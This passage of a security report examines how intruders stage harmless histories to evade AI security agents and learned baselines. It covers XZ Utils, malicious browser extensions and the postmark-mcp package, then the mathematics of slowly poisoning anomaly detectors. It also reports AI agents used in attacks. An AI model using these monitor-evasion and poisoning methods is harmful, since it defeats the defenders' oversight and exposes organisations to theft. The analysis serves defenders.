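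All this work earned Tan a maintainer's authority as well as a more lenient reading of the next patch. Collin might have asked what the strange test files were for if a stranger had proposed them, but as a maintainer, Tan could add them directly and build the packages that Linux distributors download. Part of the backdoor was only in those packages, so a distributor who read just the public source code would have missed it. Tan also wrote to a Fedora developer to get the new version included. Debian's testing version and a pre-release version of Fedora both included it.

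*Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) examines whether contribution histories could have exposed Tan. Nealon collected the histories of XZ Utils and 19 similar projects, covering 1,996 people who had proposed changes, and searched for relative newcomers who had approved their own changes without a review. Tan was one of four people left after Nealon filtered out long-standing contributors and a few odd cases. The other three were legitimate.

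Tan did not stand out among the four matches. Tan first approved an unreviewed change ten months after starting and did so 24 times in all, while one of the legitimate developers first did so after two months and did it 43 times. Nealon designed the search around what Tan was known to have done, so finding Tan was a weak test of it. The three false matches are more informative. Nealon mostly had to look beyond their recent work to clear them. One had met the previous maintainer in person and was listed as an employee on a large technology company's website. Another used a corporate email address on the same domain as the maintainer's, and the third had contributed for years under a different email address.

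*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) records a similar view among officials and practitioners, who wanted to know who develops and supplies their software, whether open-source or commercial. This is reasonable, but it has a drawback, because many good volunteers work under unverified names. Przymus and Durieux point out that maintainers who scrutinise every eager helper may drive away the people they need.

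They also warn that language models could produce believable contributions cheaply. Much of Tan's record consisted of fixing typos, updating documentation and translating menus, which are among the easiest jobs to give a model. Five hundred patches were once evidence of a great deal of effort, but a patient attacker could now build several such records at once for little more than the price of the computing.

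Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor on 28 March 2024, about five weeks after Tan added it. He was investigating why remote logins were using so much processor time and at first suspected an ordinary performance fault. As far as Przymus and Durieux could establish, nobody had used the backdoor before he found it.

### Browser extensions that turned after years

Unlike XZ Utils, browser extensions update automatically, so whoever controls a popular one can change the code on every user's computer without asking anyone.

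In December 2025, Koi, a company that sells software for vetting extensions and packages, described a group it calls ShadyPanda. Five of the group's extensions for Chrome and Edge had more than 300,000 installations between them. The most popular, Clean Master, had over 200,000. Three of the five had been in the stores since 2018 or 2019, and the stores had given them "Featured" and "Verified" badges. In mid-2024, an update turned all five into the same malware. Every hour, each infected browser fetched new instructions from the attackers' server and ran them. The extensions also reported every website the user visited.

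The long clean period applies only to these five extensions. Four million of the 4.3 million users reported for ShadyPanda had installed a different set, which the same publisher released around 2023. Koi describes two extensions in that set as spyware and gives no comparable clean period for them.

According to Koi, ShadyPanda ran crude frauds in 2023, grew bolder in early 2024, and kept getting caught, which taught it the patient approach it used with the five extensions. The dates don't fit this account very well, because three of the extensions entered the stores about five years before the frauds that supposedly taught the group to wait. The publisher may have planned the switch from the start, or it may have run an honest business for some years and then either decided that exploiting its users would be more profitable or sold the extensions to someone who thought so. Koi's evidence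 doesn't show which. The result for users in 2024 was the same, but the difference matters when estimating how many clean records attackers have staged, because some may have become useful to an attacker only after they were earned.

In July 2025, Koi reported on another set of extensions, with 2.3 million users, whose code was clean, "sometimes for years", before malicious updates arrived. But one extension that Koi later linked to ShadyPanda was harmless for only its first three days, which Koi thinks is long enough to get through a store's review.

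That later report, from the end of December 2025, raised the ShadyPanda total to 5.6 million users and connected over 100 more extensions to the group. Nine of them were actively malicious. More than 85 were clean, and Koi calls them "dormant sleepers". The evidence is that the extensions had links to servers or publishers that the group used elsewhere. Nobody has seen the clean ones do anything wrong, and some may never.

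If a security agent had to judge one of these 85 extensions, everything it could observe about the extension's conduct, including years of use and good reviews, would favour a benign verdict. The only evidence against the extension would be its associations. If Koi is right, that evidence should outweigh any further years of good conduct.

### postmark-mcp: fifteen versions in two days

The third case involves a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that uses the MCP standard to connect AI assistants to an outside service. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, had written one so that assistants could send email through its service.

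In September 2025, Koi found that a package called postmark-mcp was sending a hidden copy of every email to its developer's server. The package was on npm, a public library from which programmers download JavaScript code. Fifteen versions had worked as they should before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that copied the emails. The developer appeared to be a real software engineer in Paris with many legitimate projects.

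According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. Postmark wrote that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions", and all fifteen of those harmless versions came out within about two days. Koi warns that a tool like this can behave well for months and become part of everybody's routine before it turns malicious, which may be true of other tools but did not happen in this case.

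Most of the trust probably came from sources other than the package's own staged history, which was very short. The attacker copied Postmark's real code, so the package worked, and gave it the same name as the original. Postmark had put its version on GitHub but never on npm, so a programmer who searched npm would have found the copy and no official package to compare it with. The developer's 31 other packages would have reassured anyone who checked.

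The harm is hard to estimate. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day between them, but it guessed what share of downloads were in use and how many emails each organisation sent. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted them. Copies already installed kept forwarding email, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, did not appear until 26 September.

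An agent can easily misread a version number. Version 1.0.16 suggests that somebody has maintained a tool for a while, which is usually true. In this case, the public release dates would have immediately corrected that impression.

### Which parts of these records would reach a security agent?

| Case | Clean period | What the record consisted of | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds attackers' domain | About two years | Age and a little traffic | A better chance of passing filters that distrust new domains |
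| Elastic's test file | About two hours | One run on one machine | A good label from Smart App Control |
| XZ Utils | Two years and four months | Accepted patches, translations, code reviews | The power to approve changes and publish releases |
| Five ShadyPanda extensions | More than five years for the oldest | Installations, reviews and store badges | Automatic delivery to 300,000 browsers |
| postmark-mcp | About two days | Fifteen working versions, a copied name, the developer's other packages | Copies of users' email |

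An agent with ordinary lookup tools would read some of this directly, most likely a domain's age and a file's rating, since investigators check both routinely and each comes back as a short answer that fits easily into a prompt. That brevity is also a problem, because the agent cannot tell a "good" label earned in two hours from one earned over ten years on a million computers unless the tool also returns when the file was first seen and on how many machines.

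An agent can often also check how common something is inside the firm, but this figure can mislead in a less obvious way. If forty people at Orrin had Clean Master in their browsers, the extension would look normal there, even though all forty copies take their updates from one publisher and would have turned malicious together. The copies are therefore no more independent than the forty sessions in the agent's memory.

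Store badges, user reviews and accepted patches would seldom appear in an alert, but they lead people to trust software before any alert fires. An employee installs an extension because the store features it, or a Linux distributor accepts a new release because it comes from the project's maintainer. Later somebody adds the product to a list of approved software, perhaps with a note in the agent's memory. When an alert fires, the agent sees only the approval and has no reason to check what it was based on.

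In the XZ Utils case, an agent investigating one of the affected computers in March 2024 would have found a current package from the distributor's own servers, with a valid signature and no bad reports. It would also have found that remote logins were using more processor time than before. Freund had the same evidence and kept investigating because he still hadn't explained the extra processor time.

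## How do intruders build a harmless record inside a network, and do they have time?

Unlike the catalogue domain, the contractor's account exists only inside Orrin's network, where monitoring software logs every session. The intruders therefore have to build its harmless record where the people they plan to rob can see what it does. They can explore the network so slowly that each step looks harmless, or use a legitimate tool for innocent work until nobody finds it odd.

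### Two machines a night

Intruders rarely know in advance where the valuable files are or who can open them. Finding out is called reconnaissance, and it is easy to notice when they hurry. An account that contacts 140 machines in ten minutes would set off an alert in many networks. Orrin's intruders contact two new machines a night and reach the same 140 in seventy nights. Hostile activity this small and infrequent, which stays below alert thresholds, is called low-and-slow activity.

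Some steps will raise minor alerts anyway. Suppose that in week five the account lists the folders on a file server it has never visited. The agent decides that a contractor opened the wrong folder, sees that nothing left the firm, and closes the alert. Three weeks later the account looks up which employees are administrators. The agent retrieves the earlier case, sees that this contractor has looked in the wrong place before without doing harm, and closes the new alert too. Each verdict is reasonable for its own event, but nobody has judged the events together, and from them the intruder has learned where the drawings are and who can open them.

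These closures help the intruders most in a system like Vobbili's, where each one can become a precedent for the next. A closure would add nothing to memory under Dropzone AI's feedback rule unless an analyst had changed the verdict. The sessions would still count toward the baseline, but how far they shift it depends on how the model learns.

### A tool that is no longer new

Many security teams have a rule that raises an alert when a program runs on a machine for the first time. This is useful because intruders often bring their own software. But the rule fires only once for each program on each machine, unless the system has since dropped its record of the earlier run, so an intruder can introduce a tool by running it harmlessly before the attack.

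Backup programs suit this tactic because they read many files and send copies elsewhere, as a data thief does. If one has run at Orrin every Sunday for two months, an alert about a theft carried out with it would show a familiar program moving the usual amount of data, with only the destination changed. Remote-support, file-transfer and scripting tools offer similar cover.

Intruders can often avoid having to build a harmless record by using tools that administrators already rely on, which security teams call living off the land. CISA (2024), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, explains why this works in a joint guide with other American and allied agencies. The programs built into Windows have valid signatures and recognised file hashes, which can mislead defenders into thinking they are safe for every user. Makers of detection software may assume the same. Administrators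 who fear that the software will block their work also ask for settings that let these programs run.

CISA's red teams, which test networks by attacking them with permission, often find such tools open to every employee. They also find overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a Microsoft tool that runs programs on other computers, made because administrators use it regularly. An intruder doesn't have to build a history for these tools, because the firm's staff have already given them a good record through years of legitimate use. The intruder can take advantage of that record on the first day.

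### What the certutil note leaves out

Dropzone AI's sample note approving Emily Eaton to run certutil shows how such a record can hide an attack. Suppose Eaton works at Orrin and the note dates from March, when she used certutil to renew the certificate on the company's web server and an analyst corrected a false alarm. In June, her account runs certutil again and triggers a new alert. The note is still true, but three things may have changed since March.

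The purpose may be different, since certutil is also useful for gathering information about a network. The target may be different too. Renewing the website's certificate wouldn't explain an alert from a domain controller, a server that stores the password data for every account. Or somebody else may be using Eaton's account. In all three cases the names of the person and the program match the note exactly, so the agent will probably retrieve the note and may assume it explains the alert.

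Dropzone AI advises customers to record what something is, who owns it and how people typically use it, and to put if/then rules in a separate feature called Custom Strategies. An analyst who wanted to write "approved only if she is renewing a certificate" could record the purpose as a fact instead of leaving it out: "Emily Eaton uses certutil on the web server each March to renew its certificate." With that note, the alert from the domain controller in June would look strange, but a thief who used her account on the web server in March would still match the note.

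### Five years inside American infrastructure

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese state, is a well-documented case of long and quiet access. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory from February 2024, reports that the group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war, and found signs that it had kept its access to some victims for at least five years.

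The group usually enters through a flaw in an internet-facing device such as a firewall. It then obtains an administrator's password and often connects through the victim's own VPN, so that its traffic blends in with other users' traffic. After that it rarely uses malware. The advisory lists 20 built-in tools and commands it used to explore networks, including certutil, the scripting tool PowerShell, and ping, which checks whether another machine responds. In one case the intruders tried to scan the network with a scanner already there for the administrators.

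They also extracted the log of successful logins from one domain controller, apparently to learn when and how people signed in. Monitoring software often builds its baselines of account behaviour from the same kind of log, so an intruder who has read it knows roughly what counts as normal. In some cases the group may have used stolen accounts only during working hours to avoid triggering alerts.

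The intruders sometimes moved very slowly. At one water and wastewater organisation, they moved to four servers in nine months. From the last server, they could potentially reach systems at treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

### Stealth is not the same as building a record

The advisory shows that Volt Typhoon was patient and hard to see, but not that it built a benign history on purpose. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the attacker would have taken an action if nobody had been watching. Jia Tan did not need to translate menus to write a backdoor, and Orrin's intruders do not need seventy status checks to steal drawings, so these actions were for the sake of appearances.

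Almost everything the group did in the advisory had a more direct use than building a harmless record. It returned to the same victims over several years to check that its access still worked. It also kept copying the database of account passwords, probably from three domain controllers in four years at one victim, and twice in nine months at another. It did very little between these visits, which leaves a record too short to be reassuring. It also deleted selected log entries, which hides bad conduct but adds no evidence of good conduct.

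CISA says Volt Typhoon "may have" worked only in office hours, which is the closest the group came to shaping its record. Its five years inside networks are therefore good evidence that some attackers have time to stage a history, but there is little evidence that they do so.

If an intruder uses an account every few weeks for years, a baseline that learns from the account will come to include that use as normal activity, whether or not the intruder intended this.

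This complicates the agencies' advice on baselines. Both documents report that many organisations have none and so struggle to tell an administrator's commands from an intruder's. Defenders rarely detected CISA's red teams when the teams used built-in tools. The guide recommends baselines of network, user, administrative and application activity, with automated systems that compare new activity against them. This is sound advice for a firm whose analysts have nothing to compare an event with, but if the firm starts learning its baseline in the third year of an intrusion, it will learn some of the intruder's habits as normal. CISA does say its recommendations are not foolproof, and it tells defenders hunting for Volt Typhoon to assume the group may have been inside for a long time.

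### How long do intruders stay?

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's entry and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the incidents that Google's security consultancy Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

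Criminals can move much faster than that. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and its move to a second system. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, down from a calculated average of about 48 minutes the year before, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began taking data within four minutes (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

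Monitoring products learn from different lengths of history, and customers can often change the setting. The table uses 30 days as a round figure for comparison.

| Measure | Time | Share or number of 30-day learning windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average criminal breakout, 2025 | 29 minutes | Less than a thousandth |
| Median dwell time, all incidents | 14 days | About half |
| Median dwell time, espionage | 122 days | Four |
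| Intrusions with the BRICKSTORM backdoor | Up to nearly 400 days | Thirteen |
| Volt Typhoon, some victims | At least five years | About sixty |

Most criminals evidently don't wait long enough for their habits to become part of a baseline. Kutscher also reports that groups that specialise in breaking in now pass their access to a second group in a median of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Spies do have time, because the typical espionage case lasts 122 days, longer than even a 90-day baseline window.

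These figures measure how long intruders went undiscovered, not how long they chose to wait. A ransomware gang ends its own dwell time by demanding money, so a short dwell time may reflect the attackers' plan more than the defenders' skill. The data also leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, and the most patient attackers probably make up a larger share of those. Breakout time covers only the first move, and an intruder can still sit quietly for months afterward.

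An intruder can also stay for a long time without leaving a long record. BRICKSTORM runs on network appliances, which often can't run ordinary security software. Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the rise in the median to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often on such devices. These intruders avoid creating the record that an attacker staging a history would need. The North Korean workers come closer to a staged history, since their accounts may do real work for months, though the good record is a by-product if they mainly want the salary.

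Some tactics also don't need a full learning window. To get past a rule about new programs, an intruder only has to use a tool once without causing concern, and a single corrected false alarm can put a note in the agent's memory. Fourteen days is plenty for either. An intruder who uses a tool that administrators already use needs no time to build a record, because the tool already has one.

Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Kutscher warns that this leaves them unable to see how a long intrusion began. At Orrin, an analyst wrote the note about the catalogue domain in its ninth month, and the attack came in its fourteenth. By then, if the firm keeps logs for 90 days, the agent can read the analyst's conclusion but not the records of the visits behind it.

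### AI-assisted attacks are fast so far

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The incidents behind its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) involved "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents run much of an attack. According to the passage quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), these systems tried to break into organisations' internet-facing services in quick succession. Some attempts gave the attackers a foothold that agents or people could then use.

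None of the weaknesses the intruders exploited was new. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which a person named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. A CrowdStrike analyst told a conference that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to agents.

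An attacker who can get in before anybody reacts has little use for a good record. The NCSC also calls these AI-driven attacks noisy and easy to detect, although Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports its warning that this may change "if future frameworks prioritise stealth". The incidents reveal more about how agents break in than about what they might do afterwards, and an attacker can start building an account's history only after gaining access to it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, so groups that wanted to stay in a network for years will presumably still want to.

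Two security firms have argued that agents could help intruders build a harmless record. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* suggests that an agent could remove data in small amounts, keeping track of the operation in its own notes. Investigators did observe such notes in an AI-run campaign labelled GTG-1002, but the slow theft is a prediction. Control Risks' *The agentic shift* describes attackers who connected Claude Code to ordinary tools so that it worked much like a legitimate developer or administrator, which the paper argues automates living off the land. Acting like an administrator for one attack is still much easier than doing so every night for ten weeks to earn a record.

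### What waiting costs

Waiting costs an attacker labour, because somebody has to open the session every night, and it also risks the access itself. Let *p₀* be the chance that an immediate attack succeeds and *p₁* the chance once the account has a good record. If *h* is the daily risk of losing access, *V* the value of the theft and *L* the cost of labour, waiting *n* days pays when:

**p₁ × (1 − h)ⁿ × V − L > p₀ × V**

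Suppose an immediate theft succeeds 30% of the time, a theft after 60 quiet days succeeds 80% of the time, and the intruder has a 1% chance each day of losing the account. The account then has about a 55% chance of lasting 60 days, so an intruder who plans to wait succeeds about 44% of the time, 14 percentage points more than one who steals immediately.

For a theft worth $50,000, those 14 points are worth about $6,900. Paying a person $50 an hour to spend 15 minutes a day on the account costs up to $750, so waiting is easily profitable. For a theft worth $2,000, the gain is only about $275, which doesn't justify paying a person. If an agent can do the same work for $10, waiting is profitable for the smaller theft too.

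These numbers are invented, but they suggest which attackers would change their behaviour. A state that wants access to a water system has always had the resources to wait. Cheap agents matter more for modest targets such as Orrin, and for attackers with a hundred stolen accounts, who could never have run them all by hand. These attackers could lose 45 accounts and still have 55 with two months of good conduct, provided the losses didn't expose the rest.

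Lower labour costs do not reduce the risk of losing access. If that risk is 2% a day instead of 1%, the account has only about a 30% chance of lasting 60 days, and the overall chance of success falls to 24%. The attacker would then do better to strike at once, even if the agent's labour were free. Fast AI-assisted attacks may raise this risk. Martin reports that the NCSC warns that a forgotten key which might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". If a patient intruder got in with such a key, a noisier one may now find it too and draw investigators.

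Defenders can also raise the intruders' risk by changing passwords. If Orrin changed the contractor's password every month, the intruders would have to steal it at least twice more to complete their seventy nights. Volt Typhoon could have kept up with such changes because it repeatedly copied password databases. But each copy can leave traces that CISA tells defenders to look for, while another quiet night with a working password adds only a harmless entry to the log.

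## How far can slow activity move a learned baseline?

Orrin's monitoring software learned from seventy nights of status checks that the contractor's account opens a remote-support tool at one o'clock. It learned nothing about uploads, so the theft still raised an alert. The intruders could have tried to avoid that alert too, by sending slightly more data to the catalogue site each night until a large upload looked normal. Researchers call this poisoning the baseline. How far an attacker can move the baseline depends on how the software learns and, above all, on how much of its data comes from the attacker.

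### Why the software keeps relearning

Security companies sell this kind of monitoring as behaviour analytics, which scores new events by how far they depart from a baseline. In Canale's simulation, the baselines covered people, devices, services, jobs and containers. The software flagged pairs that had never appeared together, such as an account and a new server, and volumes far from their average. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) proposes separate baselines for each user, role, device and context, and compares users with their peers.

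A baseline goes out of date because people change jobs, shifts and software. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) built monitors to detect groups of customer accounts working together to copy an AI company's model. When Khilar set the alarm thresholds once, on early weeks of ordinary chat traffic, the monitors raised false alarms in 12% of later attack-free weeks, against an intended 1%. Factories have the same problem. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) cite a detector that became useless on later data from the same equipment.

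The software therefore has to keep learning. In the kind of system that Airbus engineers Fauvelle, Dey and Navers describe in *Protection d'un système d'information par une intelligence artificielle* (2018), behaviour that persists gradually comes to count as normal, even if it is hostile, and behaviour that has stopped gradually comes to count as odd. They call this an intrinsic defect of behaviour analytics. Faster learning means fewer false alarms after a legitimate change, but it also makes a slow attack part of the baseline sooner.

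### A baseline made from one average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how quickly an attacker can move one of the simplest baselines. A centroid detector treats each event as a point, which can be a single number, such as the megabytes an account uploads in a night, or a long list of measurements. From *n* past points the detector calculates the mean, or centroid:

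**c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n**

The detector raises an alarm when a new point lies more than a fixed radius *r* from *c*. If the contractor's account normally uploads 20 MB a night and the radius is 10 MB, the detector accepts anything from 10 to 30 MB.

The intruders want to upload 50 MB without triggering an alarm. That is three radii from the mean, and the detector accepts points up to one radius away, so they must move the mean by two radii, to 40 MB. Every night they send the largest upload that will pass, 30 MB at first and slightly more as the mean rises. Kloft and Laskov prove that the best attack on this detector puts each point exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the planned attack.

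The effect of each point depends on what the detector forgets. Suppose it keeps a fixed number of points, and each new one replaces a point equal to the current mean. Every attack point then moves the mean by 1/*n* of a radius, and after *i* attack points the displacement *D*, measured in radii, is:

**fixed window: D = i / n**

If the detector keeps everything, each new point counts for less than the one before it, because the mean already rests on more data. With *n* points before the attack begins, the displacement cannot exceed a natural logarithm:

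**all data kept: D ≤ ln(1 + i / n)**

The table shows how many attack points each kind of detector requires when *n* is 1,000.

| Shift in the mean | Fixed window | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Half a radius | 500 | About 650 |
| One radius | 1,000 | About 1,720 |
| Two radii | 2,000 | About 6,390 |
| Five radii | 5,000 | About 147,400 |

A window of 1,000 points might suit a busy web server, but an account that opens one session a night produces only about 30 points a month. With a 30-night window, the intruders need 60 nights to move the mean by two radii, which is less time than they spent at Orrin. If the detector had started with 30 nights of data and never discarded any, they would need about 192 nights.

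Keeping the full history isn't a practical defence, though, because it also slows the detector's adjustment to honest changes. If the contractor's nightly reports doubled from 20 to 40 MB after three years, the detector would go on raising alarms for another three years, even if it learned from every new report.

Kloft and Laskov also looked for a safer rule for discarding stored points. Discarding the oldest point or a random one gives no protection. When they simulated discarding the stored point most similar to the new one, the mean still moved at a steady rate, even though this rule preserves more of the variety in the data. When each event had many measurements, the mean moved faster than under the simple rule.

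### The attacker's share of the data

In these calculations, every new point comes from the attacker. When honest points arrive as well, they pull the mean back, and the pull grows stronger as the mean moves away. Let *v* be the attacker's share of the new data. An attack point pushes the mean outward by 1/*n* of a radius, while an honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. These forces balance when *v* = (1 − *v*) × *D*, so the expected displacement approaches a ceiling:

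**D = v / (1 − v)**

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can expect to move the mean by at most about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. The limit is one radius for an attacker who supplies half the data and nine radii for one who supplies 90%. To move the mean by two radii, the attacker needs more than two thirds of the data. The window length affects only how fast the mean moves. With a 30-point window and a 90% share, the expected shift after 70 sessions is about 1.9 radii.

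This favours baselines that cover many people. If 200 people at Orrin each uploaded something once a day and the software pooled their data, the intruders would supply 0.5% of it and could move the mean by about 0.005 radii. The contractor's own baseline offers much less protection, because if only one session in ten on that account is genuine, the ceiling is nine radii. If the software keeps a separate baseline for 1 a.m., every session in it comes from the intruders and there is no ceiling.

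Pooling also has a drawback. Some departments send large files every day, so a pooled baseline needs a wide radius, and a 50 MB upload might pass on the first night without any poisoning. In Canale's simulation, bulk data theft had escaped every method that kept false alarms to a manageable number. More detailed baselines, which tracked how much each account read from each table at each hour and how much data each copying process moved, then found 29 of the 39 cases. Baselines that did not separate activity by hour raised alarms on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 sudden increases in copying. However, greater detail can also increase the share of a baseline's data that one intruder supplies.

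### What the calculation assumes

Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who knows the algorithm, can see all the training data and places each point perfectly, but can only add data, not change or delete it. Orrin's intruders would have to guess where the boundary was, and guessing too high would raise an alarm. The formulas therefore describe a worst case. An intruder who had read the firm's login records, as Volt Typhoon did at one victim, could at least make better guesses about its login baselines.

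The ceiling also depends on the detector continuing to accept honest points however far the mean has moved, an assumption Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial". If the mean were nine radii away, every genuine session would lie outside the boundary, and the real contractor would set off alarms. A detector that learned only from accepted points would also lose the honest data that had been limiting the mean's drift.

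The paper later analyses a defence based on those alarms. The system tracks its false alarm rate and, if the rate passes a limit, returns to an earlier safe state and stops learning. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, the ceiling is about 0.058 radii, barely above the original 0.053. But a firm needs enough honest activity to notice that false alarms are rising, as well as a saved state from before the intrusion, and the contractor's account may provide neither.

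Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of known exploit. When the attacker supplied all the new data and the detector held 250 requests, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of them. When honest requests kept arriving, the attacker had to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For one exploit, the formula gave a minimum of 15.2%, and the simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

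Those shares are fairly small because the exploits already looked close to normal, with none more than 0.18 radii outside the boundary. The results confirm the formula well, but they do not mean that someone with 15% of an account's data could hide a theft many times larger than its usual uploads.

### When a few examples are enough

An average resists change to some degree, but a list of permitted behaviour may change after very few events. *WAPP* (2026) describes a web firewall that learns from live traffic which characters to allow in each field of a form. When malicious requests made up 0.2% of the training data for a username field, the learned rule let through about 17% of attack inputs. At 0.5% it let through half of them, and at 1% all of them. The attacker's characters could be rare in the data and still be allowed, because the rule recorded which characters had appeared and not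 how typical they were. An alert that fires the first time a program runs on a machine has a similar weakness.

The developers tried seven filters for keeping poison out of what the firewall learns. Together, the filters raised a score for resistance to poisoning from 53% to 90%. The most useful one allowed a special character only if it appeared in at least 90% of the values seen. It also stopped an attacker who spread the poison over 60 internet addresses and more than 12 hours, which was enough to pass the filters that checked for varied sources and a long period of activity.

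The firewall's default filters improved safety, but they blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames in one test and every legitimate comment in another. A 90% rule would also give Orrin little protection if the intruders produced nine tenths of an account's sessions.

### The boiling frog

Researchers often call slow poisoning a boiling-frog attack, after the fable of a frog that stays in water as it is slowly heated. An early study, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, applied the idea to backbone networks, which carry internet traffic over long distances. The detectors used principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method, to find the main patterns in how traffic on many links rises and falls together. They raised an alarm when traffic did not fit those patterns.

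An attacker can poison a detector that retrains on new traffic by adding junk traffic, known as chaff, before the real attack. After retraining, the detector's learned baseline includes the kind of change that the attack will cause. In the study, moderately longer poisoning campaigns needed far less chaff than short ones. Even small attacks could undermine a detector that otherwise worked well.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested three poisoning methods on the same kind of detector and showed that the methods could substantially improve an attacker's chance of evading it. Their defence, ANTIDOTE, uses robust statistics, methods that limit how much a minority of unusual values can change a result.

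The median, or middle value, is the simplest example of a robust method. Suppose a 30-night window contains 21 honest uploads of 20 MB from a contractor and nine uploads of 30 MB from an intruder. The mean rises to 23 MB, but the median stays at 20 MB. If the intruder supplied 21 of the uploads and the contractor nine, the mean would be 27 MB and the median 30 MB. The median would then follow the intruder more closely than the mean does, because it is less affected by the minority of uploads, which are now the honest ones.

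That makes robust statistics a sensible defence for a backbone network, where thousands of people supply the traffic and an attacker controls a small part of it. Robust statistics are much less suited to a stolen account that its owner rarely uses, because no statistical method can identify the rightful user from the uploads alone, and whoever uploads more often has the advantage.

### Detectors that are harder to move

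An autoencoder gives an attacker more to get right than a single average does. It is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal events well and strange ones badly, so a large error raises an alarm. It learns the relationships among many measurements, so an attacker who changes one measurement may disturb those relationships.

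Kravchik and colleagues tried to poison autoencoders that monitor industrial equipment. Their attacker controls one or more sensors and sends false readings, such as a low water level while a tank overflows. One method creates a series of readings between normal operation and the planned attack. The other calculates which false readings would most reduce the detector's error on that attack. No reading can raise an alarm, because the system retrains only on data that raised none. The retrained detector must also still accept normal operation.

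Both methods could poison detectors built on autoencoders, but the researchers assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Their tests on a simulated chemical plant also showed that the plant's controllers can make poisoning harder. When a sensor reports a false value, the controllers react by opening a valve or changing a pump's speed. This alters other readings, which can make the poisoned data easier to detect and less effective.

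An office network constrains an attacker less in this way. The contractor's upload can grow by a megabyte without any change in other employees' behaviour. An autoencoder at Orrin could still detect that larger uploads did not match the number of machines the account had checked, but the intruders could respond by checking more machines.

Detectors that model the flow of information between programs and files have also had some success. According to *METANOIA* (2025), one called ShadeWatcher still detected the attack after its developers put a day of attack data into its training set. That is encouraging, but it doesn't test the effect of months of gradual change. METANOIA is a detector that keeps learning and replays old scenarios to avoid forgetting them. Its developers acknowledge that this makes it more sensitive to poisoning.

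### Two attempts to stop the frog boiling

Fauvelle and colleagues proposed keeping two copies of the baseline. One learns continuously. The software scores new events against the other, which it updates only occasionally, so a gradual change can grow large enough to notice before that copy absorbs it.

The centroid model suggests that this slows the intruders but does not stop them. Everything the detector accepts must lie within one radius of the older copy, so the mean can move by at most one radius between updates. If Orrin updated that copy every 90 days, a shift of two radii would take at least 180 days instead of the 60 in the earlier example. A legitimate change in the contractor's work could also raise alarms for up to 90 days. Fauvelle and colleagues called their single fixed delay an unsatisfactory compromise and suggested setting it separately for each person and device. Their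 demonstration covered two months of simulated activity but only two days of attack, so it did not test slow poisoning.

*Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (Dey, Velay and colleagues, 2020) describes a later Airbus design that adds human judgement. An analyst labels each alert as a real attack, a false positive, or behaviour that is dangerous but authorised, such as an administrator's work. The software also stores a random sample of normal events, which it can replay to keep the model from forgetting them or use to rebuild the model.

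This should help when an analyst recognises part of an attack, but a staged history can use the same mechanism to hide one. The system compares each new alert with earlier false positives and drops it before an analyst sees it if they are similar enough. Similar false positives also become training data as they accumulate. At Orrin, the analyst was right to clear the contractor's session in week three, but under this design that decision could stop later sessions from raising an alert. The random sample offers little protection because the intruders' activity on quiet nights looks normal enough that it could be included.

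Dey and colleagues planned to test the system with an attacking AI that would gradually corrupt its learned baseline of normal behaviour. At the time, they had partly automated only two of the seven stages of an attack, reconnaissance and remote control.

### Recent tests come close to the question

Khilar's 2026 study is the most direct recent test of a slow start, although it involves customers of an AI service, not employees. In the final evaluation, Khilar's monitoring caught straightforward copying campaigns spread over many accounts in 86% to 100% of weeks. In a separate test, a campaign grew slowly during the eight weeks used for calibration, and the detection rate of every detector in the study fell sharply. Two detectors caught almost nothing.

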